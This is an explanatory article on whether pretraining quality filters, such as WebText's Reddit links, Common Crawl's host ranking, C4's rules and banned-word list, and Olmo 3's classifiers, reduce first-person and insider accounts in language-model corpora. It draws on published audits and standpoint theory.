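# Do pretraining quality filters favor third-person accounts over first-person ones?

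## What a first-person account is and how a filter could disfavor it

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, by predicting text from a very large corpus drawn mainly from the web. Developers discard most of the web pages they collect and keep those that pass a quality filter, which is any rule or model that selects documents for being better text. Do these filters keep outside descriptions of groups of people and drop people's descriptions of themselves, and does that limit what models know about how people understand themselves? Some filters sharply cut personal writing, while others keep it or even favor it. The effect on trained models is less well established than the effect on datasets.

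The suspicion that filters disfavor first-person accounts comes from the texts developers have used as examples of good writing, above all Wikipedia, which almost never uses "I" outside quotations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that a filter with Wikipedia as its standard will mostly preserve neutral, third-person prose in Standard American English, but it offers no measurements to support this. The claim is a reasonable guess, and testing it requires some care about what to count.

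### How developers make a pretraining corpus

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. Few developers publish details of how they then process those pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and gives document counts for nearly every step.

The Olmo developers started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, which held 252.6 billion documents. They first extracted the readable text from each page's code, menus and markup. They then removed spam and adult sites by address, followed by pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or contained heavy repetition. A classifier (a small model that sorts documents into classes or scores them) identified each page's language, and the developers kept only English pages. That left 38.8 billion documents,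 many of them copies, because crawlers revisit sites and the same article appears on many sites. Deleting exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion.

The developers scored pages for quality only after that. Developers judge quality in very different ways. OpenAI's WebText took pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Google's C4 relied on rules and a list of banned words. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to find pages resembling a reference corpus (text used as the example of high quality), and FineWeb-Edu ranks pages by educational value. For Olmo 3, the reference corpus consisted of chatbot conversations, instructions with model answers, and questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A page therefore counts as high quality if it resembles a helpful reply, a standard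 that doesn't obviously penalize the word "I".

In the last step, mixing, the developers sorted the web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to predict which would score best on their tests. The chosen mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. Within a topic, the best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times and the worst not at all. Web pages supplied 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. A filter's effect on web pages therefore matters far more than the amount of Wikipedia included.

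The developers sorted pages by topic but not by format (the kind of page). A patient's diary of chemotherapy and a hospital's leaflet on it probably fall under the same topic, where the choice between them depends on their quality scores.

Developers can also remove personal writing from a corpus for reasons unrelated to quality. The Olmo developers had a separate collection of academic PDFs, and they removed documents from it that tied a named individual to medical, biographical or employment details, unless the document was of a type meant for the public. This privacy step removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it.

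### Grammatical person, membership and format

People asking this question usually conflate a text's grammatical person, its writer's membership of the group it describes, and its format. In a first-person account, the writer reports their own experience as "I" or "we". A third-person account describes people as "he", "she" or "they", whoever wrote it. An insider account is a text about a group by one of its members, in any grammatical person, and an outsider account is one by a non-member. Format is the kind of document, such as a personal blog, news article or knowledge article, and is distinct from topic.

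In a typical first-person account, such as an autistic woman's blog post about her diagnosis, an insider writes in the first person on a personal blog. But an insider account can easily lack the other two features. A Deaf historian's article on the founding of a school for Deaf children might have footnotes and refer to the pupils and teachers as "they" throughout. A filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia would probably score it well, and a researcher who identified insider accounts by counting pronouns would miss it.

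A parent's blog about an autistic child is full of "I", but it is an outsider account of autistic people unless the parent is autistic too. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that caretakers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while neglecting the accommodations and reduction of stigma that autistic people themselves wanted. A filter that kept more parents' blogs would raise the share of first-person accounts in the corpus but could still tilt it away from what autistic people think. The same blog is an insider account of being the parent of an autistic child, so whether an account counts as an insider's depends on which group it is taken to describe.

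When an advocacy group writes "we", the word may mean the people concerned, their families, the paid staff, or everyone who supports the cause. A group run by relatives uses it as freely as one run by members. Often the group's page sets out demands without reporting anyone's experience, and such a page is not a first-person account.

| Text | Grammatical person | Writer's membership | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
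| Autistic woman's post on her diagnosis | First | Insider | Personal blog |
| Newspaper profile of the same woman | Third, with first-person quotations | Usually outsider | News article |
| Deaf historian on a Deaf school | Third | Insider | Knowledge article |
| Parent's post on an autistic child | First | Outsider to autistic people, insider to parents | Personal blog |
| Advocacy group's statement | First, plural | Depends on who runs the group | Organization's page |

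A program can easily count grammatical person and can, with more difficulty, identify format. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with "about" pages and trained a classifier to tell individuals' sites from organizations', using the proportions of different pronouns and the number of people named. It reached an average F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses, of 89.2 out of 100. So pronouns are good evidence of whether a person or an organization runs a site, but much weaker evidence of whether that person belongs to the group under discussion.

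An author's membership in a group is hard to establish because web text seldom comes with a record of who wrote it. Wang and colleagues add that when a text names a demographic identity outright, the writer may as easily be an outsider as a member, which they say explains why models asked to speak as a member of a group can sound like outsiders. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and of the guardrails around finished models, found that both flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. A memoir by a transgender writer and a hostile column about transgender people both contain such mentions, so this result concerns what pages are about and doesn't show who wrote them. The audit also cites earlier work that is closer to the question of authorship, in which detectors of harmful language misread slurs that queer speakers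 had reclaimed, a kind of insider language that doesn't require the word "I".

### What members know, and what they get wrong

Anthropologists use the terms "emic" and "etic" for a distinction close to this one. The linguist Kenneth Pike introduced them in 1954, taking them from the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic", according to *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020). Phonetics catalogs all the sounds of human speech in one notation. Phonemics identifies the contrasts that matter to the speakers of one language. English speakers need the difference between r and l to tell "rip" from "lip", but "great" is the same word whether it is said with a Scottish r or a London r. Pike extended this idea to behavior in general. An etic description uses categories that the researcher chose beforehand to compare cultures, while an emic description uses the distinctions that members of a culture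 treat as significant. For example, an etic description might say that a family is eating together in the morning, where an emic one would say that they are having breakfast.

Emic and etic are both kinds of description, and an observer can write either. For this reason, the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who argued with Pike over the terms for decades, insisted that they do not mean insider and outsider. A visiting ethnographer can write a good emic description, and a patient can describe her own illness entirely in the categories of a diagnostic manual. A corpus stripped of first-person accounts might therefore still contain a good deal of second-hand emic knowledge, in ethnographies and careful journalism.

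A stronger reason to care about the writer comes from standpoint theory, a family of views in feminist philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three core claims: knowledge depends on social situation, marginalized people are better placed to notice certain things and ask certain questions, and research on power should start from their lives. In an example it takes from Terri Elliot, one visitor to a building sees the entrance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp. Someone in the first visitor's position could describe the doorway accurately without mentioning the stairs.

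The main objection is that insiders also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Farmers in southern India told Harris that they fed and treated male and female calves alike, yet male calves were significantly more likely to die. The farmers said the males were weaker. Harris concluded that the farmers, who had no use for male draft animals and lived under a Hindu prohibition on slaughter, were culling the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. A corpus made up only of the farmers' own accounts would repeat the wrong explanation many times. Pike answered the wider objection by arguing that scientists' categories are themselves just the emic categories of one more community, but this does not explain why more male calves died.

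Standpoint theorists claim less for first-person accounts than their critics tend to assume. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, argues that no viable version of the theory can treat a group as having a fixed essence or its members as automatically knowing better. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, also rejects automatic privilege and maintains that outsiders can achieve a marginalized group's standpoint. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, holds that the purpose of a standpoint is to interpret marginalized people's beliefs critically, not just accept them. People work out a standpoint in this sense together through political struggle, and individual stories are at most its starting point.

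The claims that remain are enough to make the question about filters worth asking. Even a mistaken first-person account is evidence of how people understand themselves. The farmers were wrong about the calves, but they are the best source on how farmers explained the deaths. Wylie also notes a trade-off between claims that fit a rich body of local evidence and claims that apply across many settings. Encyclopedic prose leans toward the second kind, so a corpus with little else would have little local detail, even if every page were accurate. And if standpoints are collective achievements, then a group's own histories and manifestos, many of which are in the third person, may matter as much as its members' diaries.

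### How a filter could disfavor personal writing

A filter can remove first-person accounts without a rule against the word "I". Suppose a small language model is trained on Wikipedia and then scores web pages by how well it predicts their word sequences. It would assign a low probability to "I was forty when the doctor finally told me", and a page full of such sentences would score badly. But pronouns are only a small part of a page, and vocabulary may affect the score more. A filter could give blogs low scores because they discuss subjects that its reference corpus hardly covers, such as housekeeping or pregnancy, and it would then give a shop's page on the same subjects a low score too. A minimum length removes short posts, and a list of banned words can remove pages where people write plainly about their own bodies.

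Other features of personal writing can help it pass a filter. A diary usually consists of full sentences in ordinary English, while a company's page may be a string of product names and prices, so rules about symbols and common words are much more likely to reject the company's page. Lucy and colleagues expected filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors, but the filters they tested generally favored individuals, so predictions based only on how filters work can be wrong.

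### Selection ratio and keep rate

Two numbers describe what a filter does to a kind of text. The selection ratio is that kind's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before. Above 1 the filter favors it, below 1 the filter disfavors it. The keep rate is the fraction of that kind's documents that survive:

keep rate = fraction of the pool kept × selection ratio

The pool is the set of documents before filtering. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 pages, 100 are personal blogs. A filter keeps 200 of the pages, including 10 blogs. Blogs fall from 10% of the pool to 5% of the kept pages, so their selection ratio is 0.5. Multiplying that ratio by the filter's overall keep rate of 0.2 gives the keep rate for blogs, which is 0.1, or 10 of the 100.

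The two numbers can point in opposite directions. If a lenient filter keeps 90% of its pool with a ratio of 0.9 for blogs, it disfavors blogs and 81% of them survive. If a strict filter keeps 5% of its pool with a ratio of 2, it favors blogs and throws out nine in ten. For a large group with thousands of writers the ratio is probably the number to watch, because it fixes how much of a model's training goes to that kind of text. For a small group with a few dozen writers, the keep rate may decide whether the corpus contains any of them. Ratios from lenient and strict filters are also awkward to compare. A keep rate cannot exceed 1, so a filter that keeps 90% of its pool can never show a ratio above 1.11, however much it favors something. (Repeated pages, as in Olmo 3, change the sums: there one has to count every copy.)

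Ratios multiply from one step to the next because each step starts with what the previous one left. A ratio of 0.8 looks mild, but three such steps together cut a kind of text to about half its original share. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters one at a time and acknowledge that developers stack them.

### What would show a preference

To tell how a filter affects personal blogs, we need to count them in both the original pool and the finished corpus. Even then, topic and length can distort the comparison. If most blogs in the pool are about fashion, and the filter gives everything about fashion a low score, blogs will make up a smaller share of the corpus than of the pool, even though the filter treats a blogger and a clothing store alike. Length can also mislead, because many filters give longer pages higher scores.

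Lucy and colleagues used regression to predict each filter's score from a page's topic, region, length and whether an individual or an organization ran the site. This isolates the difference between individuals and organizations when the other features are equal. They also examined which pages remain when a developer keeps only the top tenth or so, and which are removed when a developer drops the bottom tenth. A kind of text that rarely scores in the bottom tenth can also be rare in the top tenth.

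*Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining corpora, ran 16 filters on texts in that dialect and in White Mainstream English from a real web corpus to see how they behave in practice. It then ran the filters on African American Language from known sources (dialogues, hip hop lyrics and social media) to see how far the results depended on the kind of text. A test of first-person accounts could follow the same plan with diaries, forum posts and oral histories.

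Controlling for variables such as topic can hide how much first-person writing a filter removes. If a filter scores everything about motherhood low, an analysis that holds topic constant may find no bias against mothers who write about themselves, even though the filter removes most of their writing. The raw ratio measures this loss, which the adjusted ratio helps to explain.

### Supply and selection

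A filter can only select from the pages it receives. Common Crawl is not a random sample of the web or of people, because its crawler works outward from a list of starting addresses that volunteers first compiled in 2008. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, an active minority of users produces most online content, and Western, educated and well-off people are overrepresented in that minority. People who have never published a page are missing before any filter runs, as are support groups that talk behind a login, where a public crawler does not go.

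A filtered corpus can contain few websites by individuals because there were few before filtering. In *AboutMe*, about three quarters of the websites belong to organizations. The filters generally favored individuals, but this modest preference was not enough to make them the majority. A reader who saw only the filtered result might well blame the filters for the shortage, even though they had slightly reduced it.

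The boundary between supply and selection depends on which stage of data collection one treats as the start. Choosing a crawl's starting addresses is also selection, as is collecting only pages that users of a certain website have linked to. For any single filter, though, supply is the pool of documents it receives, and selection is what it keeps from that pool. A developer can correct a filter's preference by changing the filter or its cutoff. But if the pool holds only three blogs by members of a small group, the developer has to find more of that group's writing elsewhere and ask whether its authors want it in a training corpus.

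## WebText and Common Crawl: pages chosen by links

A developer can choose web pages without examining their text by taking the ones that other people link to. OpenAI did this for GPT-2, the language model it announced in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they had tried Common Crawl and, like others before them, found many unintelligible documents in it. They wanted pages that people had picked out, but hiring people to sort an entire crawl would have been far too expensive, so they used links posted on Reddit. Reddit's users post links and messages in forums on particular subjects and vote each other's posts up or down.

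The developers collected every link out of Reddit that had earned at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as a sign that other users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave them 45 million links. They then used two programs to extract the main text from the pages, a step that probably discarded most reader comments. After removing duplicates and doing some further cleaning, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from links posted up to December 2017. *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for a later imitation called OpenWebText2, adds that the cleaning removed non-English pages. The developers also deleted every Wikipedia page, because so many other datasets contained Wikipedia text that keeping it could have made their test results harder to interpret.

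A rule based on links ignores the text, so it can't penalize the word "I". But WebText's rule did exclude a large body of first-person writing, namely Reddit itself. Suppose a man posts in a Reddit forum for people who stammer, describing how he rehearses his order before he walks into a café. His post gets a thousand votes but contains no link out of Reddit, so it adds nothing to WebText. Another member links to a newspaper article on the causes of stammering, and the article goes in after three votes. The man's account would have gone in too if he had told the story on his own blog and someone had posted the link. OpenAI thus used Reddit users' votes to choose pages but left out their posts. The developers of Olmo 3 later did nearly the opposite, using Reddit users' explanations as examples of good text.

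The three-karma threshold was low enough that a small group with its own Reddit forum of a few dozen members could get its members' blogs into WebText without anyone else's approval. A group with hardly anyone on Reddit depended on strangers to find and post its pages. Who used Reddit at the time therefore affected which pages were included, but Radford and colleagues' description of the dataset gives no figures on the age, sex or nationality of the people who posted and voted.

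### What the replica of WebText contains

OpenAI has not released WebText itself, according to Microsoft's catalog entry for GPT-2, although a list of its 1,000 most common domains is public. Researchers can't tell from the list how much of the corpus is first-person, because newspapers print personal essays and blogging platforms host recipes and product reviews. OpenAI did release 250,000 documents from WebText's test set. A researcher could sample a few thousand at random and count the first-person accounts, but no published audit gives such a count for WebText.

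Researchers mostly study OpenWebText, a public replica of WebText that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built in 2019. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a comparison of ten corpora, counts 8,005,939 documents in it. The shortest has 128 tokens, compared with 5 in C4, so the replica lacks the very short posts that many people write on personal pages. The comparison doesn't rank OpenWebText's domains because the corpus doesn't record each page's address.

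*Know thy corpus!* (Sharoff, 2020) comes closest to counting first-person text. Serge Sharoff, a linguist, trained a classifier to sort pages by genre and ran it on a copy of OpenWebText, on English Wikipedia, and on ukWac, a crawl of British sites whose pages nobody had voted on. A page counts as "personal" if it reports a first-person story, as a diary entry or travel blog does.

| Genre | OpenWebText | ukWac | Wikipedia |
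|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 42.0% | 19.3% | 0.9% |
| Personal | 14.9% | 11.8% | under 0.2% |
| Argument and personal combined | 3.1% | under 0.9% | under 0.2% |
| News | 5.0% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Promotion | 2.0% | 11.1% | under 0.2% |
| Reference information | 0.9% | 7.8% | 91.3% |

By these figures, less than 1% of OpenWebText is reference text, partly because its recipe leaves out Wikipedia, and about 18% is wholly or partly personal. Much of the rest is opinion columns, political blogs and discussion forums, many of which use "I" often even when they don't tell a story.

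Sharoff also identified topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. The largest topic in OpenWebText was crime and the courts. American politics, sport, electric cars and video games also ranked high, which gives some idea of what Reddit's voters liked. The second-largest topic made up 8.1% of the corpus, and its most typical words included "kids", "mother", "friend", "remember", "feeling" and "self". These words would suit a memoir, but also a novel or an advice column.

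Part of the difference between the 14.9% and the 11.8% in ukWac comes from Reddit voters' dislike of advertising, not from a preference for personal pages. If we leave promotional pages out of both corpora, the personal shares become 15.2% and 13.2%.

The rest of the difference may not be real either. Sharoff (2021), in *Genre Annotation for the Web*, ran a classifier of much the same design on ukWac again, this time counting each page under its single most likely genre, and labeled only 4.5% of it personal. On hand-labeled test pages, a third of those the classifier marked as personal belonged to another genre. It also missed about a quarter of the personal pages, most often mistaking them for arguments. Its labels do track grammatical person, since a high rate of first-person pronouns was the best positive predictor of the "personal" label in ukWac. But the drop from 11.8% to 4.5% for the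 same corpus means that none of these percentages is very reliable on its own.

British sites are also a poor baseline, because few blogging services used .uk addresses. In the 2021 study, two English crawls that weren't confined to Britain were 6.6% and 9.3% personal, well above ukWac. If the 2020 classifier's results had shown the same ratios between crawls, it would have labeled between 17% and 25% of a broader crawl personal, which is more than it did in OpenWebText. The selection ratio for personal pages could then be anything from about 0.6 to 1.3, depending on which crawl is used to represent the pool. So Reddit's voters may have mildly favored or mildly disfavored personal pages, but they probably didn't remove most of them.

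A better test would compare pages linked from Reddit posts that scored 1 or 2, which WebText excluded, with pages linked from posts that scored 3 or more. The excluded pages are the closest thing WebText has to a candidate pool. This comparison would separate the effect of the votes from the effect of what Reddit users chose to post.

WebText continued to influence data selection after GPT-2 because later developers trained classifiers to recognize pages like those Reddit users had linked to. These classifiers score pages by their text rather than by links.

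### How Common Crawl ranks hosts

Few developers now build a corpus from Reddit links alone. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. But links also affect which pages are in Common Crawl, before any developer applies a filter. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the idea that the archive contains the entire web "absolutely not true" and describes its share of all addresses as "very, very small". Common Crawl can fetch only some of the pages it knows about, so it needs a way to choose among them.

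Common Crawl chooses largely by host. A host is a named site such as www.example.org, and a blog with an address of its own, such as jane.example.org, is a separate host from its neighbors on the same platform. The first crawler, which ran until 2012, used PageRank, the measure behind Google's early search engine. Since 2017 Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality, which measures how few links a reader would have to follow to get to a host from everywhere else:

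H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over every host y other than x

Here d(y, x) is the number of links in the shortest path from host y to host x. A host that links directly to x adds 1 to its score, a host two links away adds 1/2, a host three links away adds 1/3, and a host with no path to x adds nothing.

In a hypothetical web of six hosts, a university, a charity, a shop and a personal blog all link to a newspaper, which links to none of the others. The charity also links to a second blog, run by a friend of the blogger, and that blog links to the personal blog.

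| From | Links to reach newspaper | Adds | Links to reach personal blog | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1 | 1 | No path | 0 |
| Charity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Shop | 1 | 1 | No path | 0 |
| Friend's blog | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal blog | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Newspaper | – | – | No path | 0 |
| **Harmonic centrality** | | **4.5** | | **1.5** |

The newspaper scores three times as high as the blog, so a crawler that follows the ranking will visit the newspaper first and fetch more of its pages. If the newspaper links to the blog once, the blog's score rises from 1.5 to 3.5. The newspaper adds 1, and the university and the shop add 1/2 each because they can now reach the blog through the newspaper. A link from the shop instead would raise the blog's score only to 2.5, because no other host links to the shop.

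The choice of hosts can greatly change how much personal writing a crawl contains. Sharoff's 2021 study labeled 44% of a Russian crawl as personal, roughly ten times the British figure, and traced the difference to LiveJournal, one social media site where Russians kept diaries. A blog's rank also depends on its address, because writers with separate hosts each need their own links, while an unknown diarist on a shared host has the same rank as the platform's most famous author.

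### Host rank and quality scores

If pages on well-linked hosts also scored higher on quality filters, a blog with few links would be less likely to be crawled and less likely to pass the filters. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from Common Crawl, tested for this overlap. It scored pages from the February and March 2024 crawl with twelve classifiers that developers use for filtering, then compared each host's median score with its harmonic centrality.

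Hosts' link centrality and their quality-filter scores were only weakly correlated. On a scale where +1 means that two rankings agree completely and −1 means that one reverses the other, the correlations ranged from −0.083 to +0.207. The lowest was for the DCLM classifier, which scores pages by how closely they resemble answers to instructions and simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational filter, the correlation was +0.122. The correlations are low partly because of language. DCLM's classifier was trained on English and gives far higher scores to non-English hosts, and centrality also varies with language. Among English hosts alone, the correlation rose to +0.064 for DCLM and +0.237 for FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter therefore somewhat favors well-linked English sites, but most of the variation in its scores has other causes.

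Ostendorff also simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Visiting hosts in order of centrality yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's true share of high-scoring pages would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .uk) from 422 to 223.

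Common Crawl's actual fetching showed no better match. Across 5.7 million hosts, the share of known pages that the crawler had fetched had a correlation of −0.08 with the share of fetched pages that pass GneissWeb, a filter from IBM. Ostendorff does not treat this as a defect, citing Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) for the point that Common Crawl was built as a broad sample of the web for many uses.

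Common Crawl appears to miss many newspaper pages too. It had fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts, but Ostendorff estimates that it had left 58 million high-scoring pages unfetched, half of them on hosts where it had fetched less than a fifth of the known pages. Among the missing pages whose hosts a keyword classifier could label, most were on news outlets and scholarly archives. Size may explain this, since a crawler can fetch a blog's forty posts in a few minutes, while a newspaper may have a million articles. However, about 80% of the missing pages were on hosts that the classifier couldn't label, and some of those may be personal sites. The estimate also covers only addresses already in Common Crawl's records, so it may omit blogs that no crawled page links to.

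Ostendorff's proposed remedy could matter more for personal writing than the current ranking does. It would fetch three pages from each host, score them, and crawl deeply only where the scores are high. A few pages give a fair idea of the rest of a host because about half the variation in quality scores lies between hosts. In simulations, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, but nobody has yet tried it in a live crawl.

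Under such a policy, a filter would affect which pages are archived in the first place. Today a developer who thinks a filter is unfair to diaries can refilter Common Crawl. If the crawler had stopped after three low-scoring diary entries, the rest would not be in the archive. Ostendorff acknowledges that the policy could reduce the representation of languages, regions and kinds of content that the classifiers score poorly, and suggests reserving part of the budget for broader exploration.

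### Whether "well linked" means "written by outsiders"

Choosing pages by links doesn't necessarily favor outsider accounts, even though institutions tend to attract links, mostly write about people in the third person, and often have staff who don't belong to the groups they describe. A newspaper's host also carries its personal essays, and a charity's host may carry dozens of patients' stories. These pages benefit from their host's rank as much as the news reports and leaflets do. A popular blog can also have more links than a provincial newspaper.

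Links favor accounts that someone outside the writer's circle has noticed. Suppose thirty members of a small religious community keep blogs that all link to one another, but nobody else links to them. Each blog has a harmonic centrality of 29. Then a newspaper with direct links from 10,000 hosts links to one of the blogs. That blog gains 1 from the newspaper and 1/2 from each of the 10,000 hosts, which raises its score to about 5,030. The other 29 blogs are one link further away and gain about 3,330 each.

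Harmonic centrality penalizes isolation much more than it penalizes blogs. A community needs only one link from a prominent site, because its members' links to each other spread most of the benefit. Without such a link, the community stays near the bottom of the rankings, no matter how much its members link to each other. It will probably stay there for some time, since Ostendorff found that host rankings correlated at 0.85 or higher with those up to 15 months later.

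Reddit's rule worked differently, because three votes from members counted as much as three votes from strangers. But a member's account still had to be on a page outside Reddit, and someone had to post a link to it. In both cases, the insider accounts most likely to get through are by people who already write for the public. An essayist with a large following may understand her own group very differently from a member who writes for twelve friends, and a corpus could include plenty of writing by well-known essayists but almost none by members with so few readers.

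None of this has been measured directly. Ostendorff's study relates rank to quality scores but doesn't distinguish personal sites from institutional ones. A direct test is possible because Common Crawl publishes its host rankings, and Lucy and colleagues have shown that a classifier can separate individuals' sites from organizations' with good accuracy. Applying such a classifier to the ranked hosts would show how low individuals' sites rank and how many of their pages the crawler doesn't collect.

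## C4: rules and a list of banned words

In 2019 a team at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, to train a language model called T5. They took a single snapshot of Common Crawl, from April of that year, and cleaned it with a few simple rules about the text on each page, without using links or votes.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that most of the snapshot was menus, error messages and repeated boilerplate rather than natural language. They also wanted to remove computer code, placeholder text and offensive language. None of their rules mentions grammatical person, but most could incidentally remove some personal writing.

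| Rule | Target | Personal writing it could also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only lines ending in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Menus and buttons | Poems, and paragraphs that end in a smiley |
| Keep only lines of three or more words and pages of five or more sentences | Fragments | Short diary entries |
| Drop every page with a word on a public list of "bad words" | Pornography and abuse | Frank accounts of sex, and reclaimed slurs |
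| Drop lines with the word "Javascript" | Browser warnings | Almost none |
| Drop pages with the phrase "lorem ipsum" | Placeholder text | Almost none |
| Drop pages with a curly bracket | Computer code | Programmers' blogs |
| Keep one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage | Duplicates | Pledges or prayers that members of a group repost |
| Drop pages that a language detector rates less than 99% likely to be English | Other languages | Posts that mix English with another language |

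Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published three versions of C4 that show how much text the rules removed. Before cleaning, the English part of the snapshot had 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. Applying every rule except the word list left 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, a loss of about 86% of the tokens. The word list then removed 8% of the remaining documents (30 million) and 21% of the remaining tokens.

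Dodge and colleagues examined only what the word list removed, so the effect on personal writing of the much larger cut made by the rules is unknown. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the report on a later and larger corpus, gives some idea of which rules matter most. Its developers tried C4's rules on pages they had already cleaned and deduplicated. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of tokens, while the length rule removed 4.3% and the curly-bracket rule 2.8%. They judged that the punctuation rule removed too much and replaced it with a milder one, which drops a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. A blog post with a smiley at the end of every paragraph could still be dropped under the milder rule, but a post with only one or two would lose nothing.

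### A word list from an image library

C4's list of banned words came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock images. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Its engineers asked what they wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, and acknowledged that the answer was subjective. This is a sensible way to choose words for a search box, where leaving out a harmless suggestion does little harm, but deleting every page that contains one of the words does much more.

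In 2022, the researcher Will Orr interviewed one of C4's creators and asked why the team had used someone else's list. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), Orr reports that none of the nine engineers on T5 was responsible for the dataset, that they were reluctant to impose their own idea of good web content, and that Google wouldn't have let them release their own exclusion list. The creator called the public list "the best bad option" and described the loss of marginalized people's text as "somewhat expected but not intended".

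Because one listed word removes a whole page, long pages run a greater risk than short ones. Suppose a writer uses a listed word once in every 10,000 words on average. The chance that a page of *n* words contains none is then:

chance of passing = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A 400-word post would pass 96% of the time and a 5,000-word memoir 61% of the time, even though the writer is no cruder in the memoir. The sizes of the published versions fit this pattern. The documents the list removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, and those it kept about 430.

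The list also affected T5's vocabulary. The developers drew the model's English tokens from the cleaned text, so T5 has no token for "sex" and processes the word as "s" followed by "ex".

Developers of other corpora reused the list. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was also used for mC4, Google's multilingual successor to C4. *IT5* (2022), which presents a set of Italian models, describes a less strict version. The developers hand-picked a subset of the Italian and English lists and removed only the sentences containing those words, so a memoir with one listed word would lose a sentence instead of being removed entirely.

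### What the audit found in C4

Google Patents contributed more tokens to C4 than any other site. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, and scientific publishers such as PLOS and Springer. Almost everything on these sites is in the third person, but they are a poor guide to the corpus as a whole. Google Patents supplied about 90,700 documents, or roughly one in 4,000 of C4's documents. Personal blogs could easily outnumber patents many times over without any one blog coming near the top 25.

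Dodge and colleagues also looked up where a sample of 175,000 pages was hosted. Just over half were in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some Indian and Nigerian writers no doubt use American hosting companies, so the imbalance among writers is smaller than the imbalance in hosting, but it probably still exists.

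Third-person text about a group can also be more or less positive depending on the outlet. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. In *New York Times* articles the gap was 4.5 points, and in articles from Al Jazeera, a Qatari broadcaster, there was no gap. News articles from both outlets are mostly in the third person.

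### What the word list removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed and used a program to group them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. The other 69% included documents about medicine, science, law, religion, gaming and infant care, as well as hate speech.

They then searched for 22 patterns that match words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with deletion. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares two probabilities:

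PMI = log [ P(deleted, given that the page mentions the word) / P(deleted) ]

A word scores zero if pages that mention it are removed at the average rate, and above zero if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual") scored highest, while words for race and ethnicity scored lower. The high score for "heterosexual" suggests that the list penalized discussion of sexuality in general, although straight people seldom need the word to describe themselves.

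Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With a sample this small, either figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, most of the deleted pages that mentioned lesbians or gay men were the kind the list was meant to remove.

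Dodge and colleagues thought identifying each page's writer was neither feasible nor ethical, so they used dialect as a rough substitute. They labeled each page with its most probable dialect, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. The selection ratio is each dialect's keep rate divided by the list's overall keep rate of 92%.

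| Dialect | Pages removed by the list | Selection ratio | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.6 | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.7 | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1.0 | 97.8% |
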